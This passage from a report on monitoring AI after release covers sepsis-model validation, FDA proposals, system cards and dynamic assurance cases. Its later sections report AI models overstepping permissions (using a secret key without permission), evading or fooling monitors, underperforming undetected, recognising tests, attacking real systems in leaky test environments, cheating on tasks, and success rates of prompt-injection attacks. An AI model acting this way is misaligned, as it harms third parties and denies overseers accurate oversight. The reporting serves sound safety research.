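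Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, with sepsis in 7% of them. The model scored 0.63 at ranking patients with sepsis above those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

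At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the roughly 6,900 hospital stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

Part of the gap came from how Epic had defined a correct answer. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after the intervention. A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis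 detection* (2024), supported excluding those scores. The model looked accurate on predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then clinicians already suspected it, so an alert would have given them no new information.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, about 7% of those with sepsis. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of sepsis patients it already missed. The score of 0.63 doesn't depend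 on the threshold. Epic's point about local tuning is stronger, and later evidence supports it.

Epic had started work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic also adopted an international clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Each health system had first tuned the model to its own past patients. Even so, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a threshold copied from one hospital could work badly at another.

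False alerts remain common. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The result looks much worse when researchers judge each prediction separately instead of each hospital stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for each true one when counting by prediction. A hospital that agrees on an alarm level for false alerts therefore has to specify whether it is counting by prediction or by hospital stay.

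The original model stayed in use even after better evidence and a better version were available. By Epic's figures, more than 100 health care organisations still used it in August 2025, three years after the new model's release. The original had not been certified, so no certifier could withdraw it from use.

US law excludes some tools that support a clinician's decision from the FDA's rules, provided the clinician reviews the recommendation independently. Independent review is difficult when a score is proprietary, although Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Without certification, no outside tester listed the remaining risks, and nobody set conditions of use for hospitals to accept. Clearance might not have prevented the problem, since the FDA can accept retrospective evidence of the kind Epic had under the 510(k) route. But it would have made reporting serious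 failures mandatory and allowed the regulator to demand a study.

The Michigan hospital had one part of a working handover, because nurses could see a problem and somebody had the authority to act on their complaint. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the hospital paused the model's alerts in April 2020, weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. But nurses can't notice alerts that never come. Discovering that the model missed two-thirds of cases required researchers with access to the records. A hospital that buys an uncertified system can check for missed cases itself by running the system silently on its own patients before staff see any alerts.

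### How much monitoring to require

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Manufacturers wanted the agency to rely on rules they already follow. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, argued against building "new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI". Manufacturers must already have quality systems that collect feedback, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and lead to improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that companies already review device logs as well as complaints.

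Using the existing system would avoid duplicate paperwork, and a good quality system could include monthly sensitivity figures. But a company can have an excellent complaints procedure and still learn nothing about errors that nobody notices. The FDA could address this within the existing rules by specifying what the maker of a diagnostic tool should measure, how often, and which results should lead to action.

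The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) proposes monitoring that ranges from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's risk. It also proposes standards for vendors, including performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to inform users. The association argues that hospitals often can't see how the products work, and that small and rural hospitals lack the staff to evaluate them.

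These are good reasons to make the vendor responsible for the analysis, though hospitals would still have to supply the radiologists' findings for a product like the X-ray tool. The association also wants the FDA to exempt decision support tools from the monitoring standards, arguing that hospitals often build them for a short-term purpose. An exemption may be sensible for a tool that one hospital uses for six months, but exempting every decision support tool could also exempt a product like the Epic model, which hundreds of hospitals used for years.

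Coleman and Pencina propose focusing extra monitoring on devices that are both unpredictable and able to cause serious harm. They call a device unpredictable if it may give different outputs for identical inputs, whether the inputs come close together or far apart in time. Devices that adapt to new data would be tested repeatedly on the manufacturer's original test set, at increasing intervals if the results stay stable. Devices with variation built into their programming would be monitored for errors and safety events in live use. Hospitals with the same device would pool summary results in a shared registry, without exchanging patient records.

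This plan is cheap, and the registry would allow the comparisons between hospitals that reveal a local fault. However, predictable devices can fail too. The original Epic model was a form of logistic regression, a fixed formula that gives the same score for the same data, and the X-ray tool gives the same answer for the same image. If new scanner software made the X-ray tool's answers wrong, it would be consistently wrong, and a repeat of the original test would still show 92%. Coleman and Pencina's criterion would probably leave both tools with only routine safety checks.

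In August 2026 the FDA suggested another way to sort devices, in a discussion paper on those that use generative AI, which produces new text or images (FDA, 2026). The FDA asked how to monitor these devices after release and proposed rating their risk by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this structure in principle. Unlike variability, these two measures would separate an X-ray tool that assists radiologists from one that clears images without them. They don't cover whether anyone would notice an error, which made a big difference at Michigan.

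Some researchers want stricter requirements than any of these groups. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that, after clearance, manufacturers run trials with at least 2,000 patients and measure outcomes that matter to patients. A trial of that size would suit a tool for a common condition. For the X-ray tool, it would include about 20 patients with a collapsed lung, and the tool would miss one or two of them, far too few to show any effect on survival. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. If the X-ray tool's clearance lasted two years, even a single hospital could detect a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 90% within that time. An expiry date would also give the manufacturer a strong reason to obtain the hospitals' results.

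### The FDA's next step

The discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. On 18 November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI is seeking US hospitals to help build the method, which is meant to measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

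Schabacker also questioned how much protection a clinician's review of AI-read X-rays provides if nobody audits how often reviewers catch serious errors. He wanted hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene when a device fails.

The contract could provide figures on how often a device is right and how often people use it, which MAUDE and the recall database lack. That depends on whether hospitals collect correct answers independently of the device and whether ECRI can publish results for named products. If participation is voluntary, the first hospitals to join will probably be large ones that already monitor their AI, and the data will not cover the small hospitals that the American Hospital Association worries about.

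## General-purpose models and agents after release

A medical device reaches hospitals with a stated use, but the same general-purpose language model may write software for a bank and summarise X-ray reports for a hospital. It may also work as an agent, acting through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so its errors can delete files or send messages.

Organisations that follow risk standards begin with a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that this is hard for general-purpose models because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software it interacts with. Most of this happens after release.

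### What takes the place of a certificate

Usually no outside body certifies a general-purpose model. Each part of certification has a rough substitute:

| In certification | For a general-purpose model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier's decision | The developer's decision to release | The company that decides also sells the product |
| Certificate and assurance case | System card or risk report | It describes a model rather than one use of it |
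| Conditions of use | Usage policy and built-in safeguards | The developer can change them at any time |
| Monitoring plan | The developer's own monitoring | Outsiders can rarely check it |

Developers use their own rules to decide whether to release a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for hacking ability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which at that level requires safeguards even for use inside the company. A review forum within Google DeepMind approves model releases (Google, 2026).

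System cards are technical reports on how a developer built, tested and released a model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls them an important mechanism for public accountability. A risk report has a wider scope and can carry a finding from one model to the next. After a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' or users' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 adopted the new rating from the August risk report. A rating in words is hard to compare with later observations unless the developer also says which events would change it.

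The model also keeps changing. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month it had corrected the card's health scores and added appendices on two sibling models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered updates to the siblings on 7 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A company that built a product on Astra in September could have moved to a successor within eleven weeks. Unless its monitor records the model version with every measurement, nobody will know which card applies to the results.

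### Two risks in one system card

The Astra card is a good test of whether a system card can serve as a handover, because OpenAI reports both what its testers found and what it will monitor.

Astra may overstep its permissions while doing useful work. To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI had both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so mistakes could not damage live systems. An automated monitor graded the results by severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 means that the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

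Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received any at severity 4. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages.

The matching commitment in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is to monitor for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, through a system that parallels the company's internal one. This covers several parts of a handover: the risk is defined precisely enough that instances can be counted, the evidence is reported with its limits, and the company that does the monitoring has the data.

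OpenAI cautions that the simulation mainly informs it about internal risk, because customers' tasks differ from its employees'. Monitors of outside use therefore start without an expected flag rate or an alarm level. OpenAI could treat 0.063%, or about 630 flags per million tasks, as a provisional baseline, replace it with the rate from the first month of outside use, and name the increase that would trigger a review. The absence of severity 4 flags in 54,218 tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by the rule of three it is consistent with a rate of up to one in 18,000, or 55 per million.

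The other risk is that Astra may evade its monitor. Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI's monitor reads both the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text.

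This weakens the evidence on the first risk, because the monitor that raised the 34 flags judged misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. As an invented example, if it caught 80% of Sol's serious oversteps but only 40% of Astra's, 73 flags would mean about 91 real cases for Sol and 34 flags would mean 85 for Astra, so almost all of the improvement would disappear. OpenAI did find that many highly destructive actions are visible without the reasoning, and Astra also did better than Sol in tests that counted actions. But the size of the improvement in the simulation remains uncertain until someone measures how many cases the monitor misses for each model.

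OpenAI promises to investigate why its monitors detect less, and to look for methods that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. It warns that similar declines in future models would leave it with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. A full handover would include a key control indicator based on that warning. Testers could plant known misbehaviour in each new version's records, measure the share the monitor catches, and agree on the share below which OpenAI would stop relying on the monitor.

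Customers need some of the card's findings too. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This suggests that companies should have to tell their agents what is off limits as a condition of use. But companies have to find this advice in a long public document, and nobody has asked them to accept responsibility for following it.

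### Who can see what happens after release

Information about a released model comes from three sources, and different organisations hold each of them.

| Source | What it covers | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage | Which products use the model, how often, and with which tools | The developer and cloud companies |
| Application-level use | What people do with a product, and what they do with its answers | The company that built the product, and its customers |
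| Impacts and incidents | Who benefits and who gets hurt | Users, victims, hospitals, the police and regulators |

Suppose a software company uses a general-purpose model to build a program that writes up doctors' notes. The model's developer can count the requests and may be able to read them. The software company sees which sentences doctors correct. Only the hospital learns that a patient received the wrong dose because a doctor overlooked an error in a note, and it may not know which model wrote the note. All three have to share information to trace the harm back to the model, but there may be no contract that requires them to.

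Google says its staff ask for user feedback, study logs for new patterns of use, and follow social media and reports from trusted partners. Together, these sources can reveal problems that nobody listed in advance, but studying the logs means examining conversations that people thought were private.

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 to study how people use its models without having analysts read their conversations. A language model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and short description for each group. Clio then removes groups with too few users and checks the descriptions for remaining private information. Analysts see, for example, that many people ask for help with tenancy disputes.

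Clio draws its groups from the data instead of a fixed list, so it can reveal uses that the testers never considered. But the minimum group size that protects privacy will hide a dangerous use by five people. Clio's descriptions also depend on a model's judgement, so someone has to check samples for mistakes.

Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, which tracks the work tasks that people give to Claude. OpenAI researchers published a study of ChatGPT use in 2025 in which automated classifiers sorted the messages, so no person had to read them. Google researchers built Urania, a version of the Clio method with differential privacy. Urania adds random noise at chosen steps to give users a mathematical guarantee that the published result hardly depends on any one conversation, but the noise makes small groups even harder to see.

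These methods also miss whatever the company leaves out of the data. When Williams and colleagues forecast ChatGPT's misbehaviour, they excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products. They had good reasons, including privacy, but the excluded traffic contains many of the uses in which an error would affect a third party.

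Monitoring for deliberate misuse requires investigators as well as statistics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and hacking. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities where it thought this appropriate. But the report includes only operations that investigators found, so it can't show whether misuse is becoming more common.

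### What the EU Code and California's SB 53 require

Two sets of rules now address monitoring or incidents for the most capable models. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for these models. Those duties are separate from the ones for high-risk systems in Articles 72 and 73. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and binds developers directly.

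| | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Required | Largely left to the developer's published safety framework |
| Incident reports go to | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

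Under the Code, developers monitor a model to check whether its risks are still acceptable and whether they need to update the model report they gave the AI Office. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Developers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, with some exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

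The Code resembles a handover because it requires developers to update the report. A developer must revise it when there is reason to think that the justification for releasing the model no longer holds, for instance because people have connected the model to new tools. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months. But the Code lets each developer choose its own indicators, so two companies can both comply without publishing anything an outsider could compare.

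SB 53 has a narrower purpose. A "critical safety incident" is one of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

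A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only the last of the four events can be reported before anyone has been harmed. As under Article 73, a developer that monitors little may have nothing to report. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a company's own staff may use a model for months before its release.

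### Tests that a model can recognise

Monitors compare the rate they observe with the rate testers measured, which is misleading if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and never oversteps in those. The testers will measure 0.2%. A monitor who later finds 2% will look for a change in the model's behaviour when there was none. A monitor whose tools catch only a tenth of the cases will also measure 0.2% and wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

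Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested in 41% of samples, and in 51% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

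Counting such remarks probably understates how often models recognise tests. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 through tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers. The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 27% of cases. When a separate copy of the model read the same records and had to say whether they came from a test, it answered correctly almost every time, and it recognised at least 98.9% across all the traditional tests.

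Tests built from real conversations largely avoid this. The same model classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. These tests also forecast changes better than OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Across several model releases, the actual rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven.

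However, when Williams and colleagues tested the simulation on GPT-5.4, it was on average no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation's forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was more useful when rates changed substantially, giving the closer forecast for eight of 11 such behaviours. A monitor could therefore use the previous model's observed rates as the baseline and the simulation to flag rates that are likely to change.

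Realistic tests for agents are harder to build because the tool responses have to be convincing. In Williams and colleagues' first attempts with coding tasks, a judge model shown a real and a simulated run together picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original codebase, examples of past tool responses and other background raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

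The figure for Astra was a less convincing 42.6%. OpenAI also found signs of test recognition in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test recognition that appears in the written reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, but a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

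### An assumption nobody was watching

In 2026, several developers discovered that test environments they believed were cut off from the internet were not. They use these environments to measure hacking skill by asking a model to break into a made-up target. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during such tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products, which is reasonable only if the environment is sealed.

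Nobody was checking that the connection was closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the lapse to a misunderstanding between the company and its test partner, Irregular, neither of which knew the connection was open. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic began its review in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed a set of records.

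On a tester's list, "the environment has no internet access" would be an assumption with an indicator that is unusually easy to measure. An automatic check can try to reach an outside address before and during every test. The alarm level is one successful connection, and the action is to stop the test. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and now sets requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. The check would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

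Anthropic could check for other past incidents only because it had stored records. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, the company considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, Mythos 5 still continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

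Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave worse, although people usually worry that it will make the model behave better. Mythos 5 and an internal research model caused harm while stating, wrongly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this mistake, because many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume that it is in one. Claude Opus 4.7, however, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

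Anthropic also ran its monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning made the activity look harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. However, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model's reasoning described the harm it had done. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and raising an alarm if either run flags something, would have caught both incidents, but it would also cost more and cause more false alarms.

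The tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, because none combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has added such a test. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure is a doubtful baseline for their behavior in real environments.

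SB 53 would probably not have required a report on these incidents. Anthropic describes no deaths or injuries, nobody stole a model's weights, and the models did not try to conceal what they did. The EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, although it is debatable whether it covers a test that goes wrong before release. Anthropic published its findings anyway, but SB 53's definitions would probably allow another company to stay silent about similar incidents.

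### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the monitoring described so far. People run the model on their own computers, so there is no central log, and nobody can recall the copies. In the earlier formula for total harm, the time from detection to effective action then has no upper limit. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it and can remove its safeguards.

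Cloud companies that host an open-weight model have logs, websites count downloads, and researchers can search public collections for modified versions. These sources do not show how many people use private copies or what they do with them. Monitors therefore depend mainly on reports of harm, and the response usually has to happen outside the model, for example by repairing the software that the model helps people attack.

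Open weights have one advantage for monitoring. A downloaded copy doesn't change unless its owner changes it, so anyone can repeat the original tests on the same model years later. A developer can also offer the model through its own service for a few months before publishing the weights. If the record of real use is bad, the developer can still withdraw the model. The trial period delays the benefits of open release, and it can't show what people will do once they can remove the safeguards.

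Outsiders can test a model on real conversations even without the developer's logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to decide whether to release a model. The researchers tested the method with WildChat only on OpenAI's models.

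Public trackers run the same tests on many companies' models, which allows the models to be compared. In an invented example, a tracker measures how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. One model cheats in 1% of runs, another in 4% and a third in 51%.

Small gaps in such a ranking mean little. If each of the 25 scenarios has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, so a single scenario could explain the difference between the first two models. A model that scores 51% must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios.

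Outside testers may also work with the developers whose models they compare. Gray Swan, a company that builds attack tests for AI systems, worked with OpenAI on the Astra system card. It used 1,810 attacks that hide harmful instructions in material an agent reads, and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester that works with a developer is not a fully independent judge of its models, though its results are still useful. Models may also recognise a tracker's scenarios as tests. Customers can still use a tracker to choose between agents and to notice when a new version does much worse than the last. They have to check a sample of finished tasks to learn how often an agent cheats in the work it does for them.

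## How monitoring changes the certificate

A company that finds its AI agent cheating can stop using it. When a certified system performs badly in operation, someone also has to decide what happens to its certificate, because other users rely on it.

### From an alarm to a decision

The certifier can confirm the certificate, narrow it (for example by excluding a make of scanner), suspend it or withdraw it. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a suspension is temporary and can apply to only part of the certificate's scope, while a withdrawal revokes the certificate.

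The hypothetical study of patients without chest drains shows how a finding can change the certificate. Suppose the X-ray tool flags 340 of the 400 cases, below the alarm level of 355.

1. The study coordinator checks that the alarm is real by looking for duplicate patients, copying errors and doubtful diagnoses. This can take weeks, so the provider adds the agreed warning to the tool's results straight away.
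2. The provider looks for the cause. Its engineers could digitally erase the drains from X-rays that show one. If the tool then misses many of these cases, it has been relying on the drains.
3. The certifier works out which claim in the assurance case is false.
4. The certifier decides what to do about the certificate.
5. The testers turn the finding into a test for the next version.

The main claim about the tool, that it finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs in adults, may still be true. If 40% of patients have no drain and the tool finds 85% of those cases, finding about 97% of the others would bring it to 92% overall. But the supporting claim, that the tool works about equally well with and without a drain, is false. The certifier could keep the 90% figure but require the provider to publish the 85% figure next to it. It could also forbid hospitals from using the tool to decide which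 untreated patients a radiologist sees first.

The new test needs new patients because the provider may train the next version on the 400 study cases, and a good score on those cases would then prove little.

In a large assurance case, it can be hard to find every claim that a change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that traces which parts of a case an update or a persistent alert affects, and uses cost estimates to help decide which evidence to renew first. After a scanner update, for example, the X-ray tool's provider would have to renew its evidence on sensitivity and specificity, but probably not its evidence that the "not analysed" warning works.

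Sometimes more people are harmed even though every claim in the assurance case still looks true. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) conclude in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that the design is then incomplete. If the harm exceeds the agreed target, they consider the design unsafe and say operation should stop. Suppose the X-ray tool still has 92% sensitivity and radiologists still read carefully, but twice as many patients go untreated. Perhaps the radiologists' reports reach the wards too late, and the assurance case didn't cover their delivery.

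### Assurance cases that change in operation

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes keeping the assurance case up to date throughout a system's life, so that engineers can act before an accident happens. They identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor those points in operation, use the data to update their confidence in the claims, and change the system or the argument in response.

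Engineers disagree about how much of the safety case should change. Denney, Menzies and Pai write that arguments should not need frequent updates, because an argument that has to change after release was invalid from the start. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues instead that providers have to renew claims and evidence as the system changes, because they keep retraining AI models and connecting them to new tools, which invalidates old evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) takes a middle position on automated vehicles, saying that the argument should never be invalid while vehicles are in service, but that field data can show that it needs an update before the risk becomes unreasonable.

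A reasonable compromise is to update the figures routinely and change the reasoning only when a finding shows it is wrong. A new monthly sensitivity for the X-ray tool normally changes only a figure in the case, while the drain study would change the reasoning.

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues extended dynamic safety cases to the most capable AI models. Their proposed system links the claims in a safety case to live measurements and partly automates the revision of the case. They demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. This is a good choice because a developer can repeat hacking tests on every new version.

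Developers have committed to much less. Google DeepMind writes that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises research on frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the release decision, whereas safety engineers maintain a case from the start of development until the system is retired.

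The measurements are also a weak point. According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors that check a system while it runs typically report only whether it has broken a limit, not how likely it is to fail. Denney and Pai show one way to update a probability. In their taxiing example, the barrier that should switch off the camera-based guidance had worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. They suppose that it then works in 6 of 10 taxi operations and add the counts, which gives 30 of 42, or 71%. This lower figure, together with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, produces the rise in risk from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi operations mentioned earlier.

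Adding the counts is valid only if the flight tests were representative of real operation. Denney and Pai state this assumption and expect the safety case to justify it.

### When test and field results disagree

Whether the invented X-ray tool keeps its certificate depends on this assumption. In certification, the tool found 460 of 500 cases, or 92%. Suppose a later review of 200 cases at the hospitals shows that it found 170, or 85%. Pooling the two gives 630 of 700, or exactly the certified 90%.

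The provider could argue that the claim still barely holds, but the pooled result would not have passed the original test. The 92% result passed because its one-sided lower limit was almost exactly 90%, and the pooled result's lower limit is about 88%.

The tool's sensitivity also appears to differ between the two samples. If it were the same in both, a gap of seven points or more would arise by chance only about once in 190 comparisons. The 95% interval for the field result runs from about 80% to just under 90%, so the review alone is evidence that the claim is false in use.

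Pooling also makes the result depend on how many cases the testers collected. If they had tested 1,000 cases and the tool had found 920, the same field review would give a pooled figure of 90.8%. The tool would look better because the provider ran a larger test before release, although hospitals would be missing just as many patients.

The certifier needs to know which hospitals the 200 cases came from. Suppose half came from the three test hospitals, where the tool found 92 of 100, and half from the other 17, where it found 78 of 100. The tool then works as certified at the test hospitals and much worse elsewhere. The overall figure of 85% is also too high, because the three test hospitals supplied half of the reviewed cases but see only 15% of the patients. Weighting the results by the number of patients gives a sensitivity of about 80%, or roughly 200 missed cases a month.

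| Reading of the results | Sensitivity | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are alike and the gap is chance | 90% overall | Keep the certificate for now and review more cases |
| The tool does worse everywhere than in the test | 85% | Suspend the 90% claim until the provider finds the cause |
| The tool does worse only outside the test hospitals | 92% and 78% | Narrow the certificate to the test hospitals; test each of the others before restoring it |

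The first reading is the least plausible. If the tool found about 85% of cases at both groups of hospitals, the certifier should suspect either that something changed over time, such as a faulty update, or that the test cases were unusually easy. It should also check how the reviewers found the missed cases. If they counted only misses that hospitals had already noticed, the true sensitivity is below 85%.

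The certifier can compromise by giving the test results less weight. If each test case counts for a fifth of a field case, the tests contribute 92 of 100, and the combined figure is 262 of 300, or 87%. The certifier should set the weight before anyone sees the field results, because otherwise the provider will argue for whichever weight lets it keep the certificate.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, deal with the same problem by penalising bad results. Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. In operation, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the software misses at least half of the nearby cones. If two of the ten frames are violations, simply adding eight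 successes and two failures to the much larger test counts gives a rate of 95.6%, which hides the recent failures.

Herd and Heinemann instead divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For *r* clean frames and *s* violations, the three are

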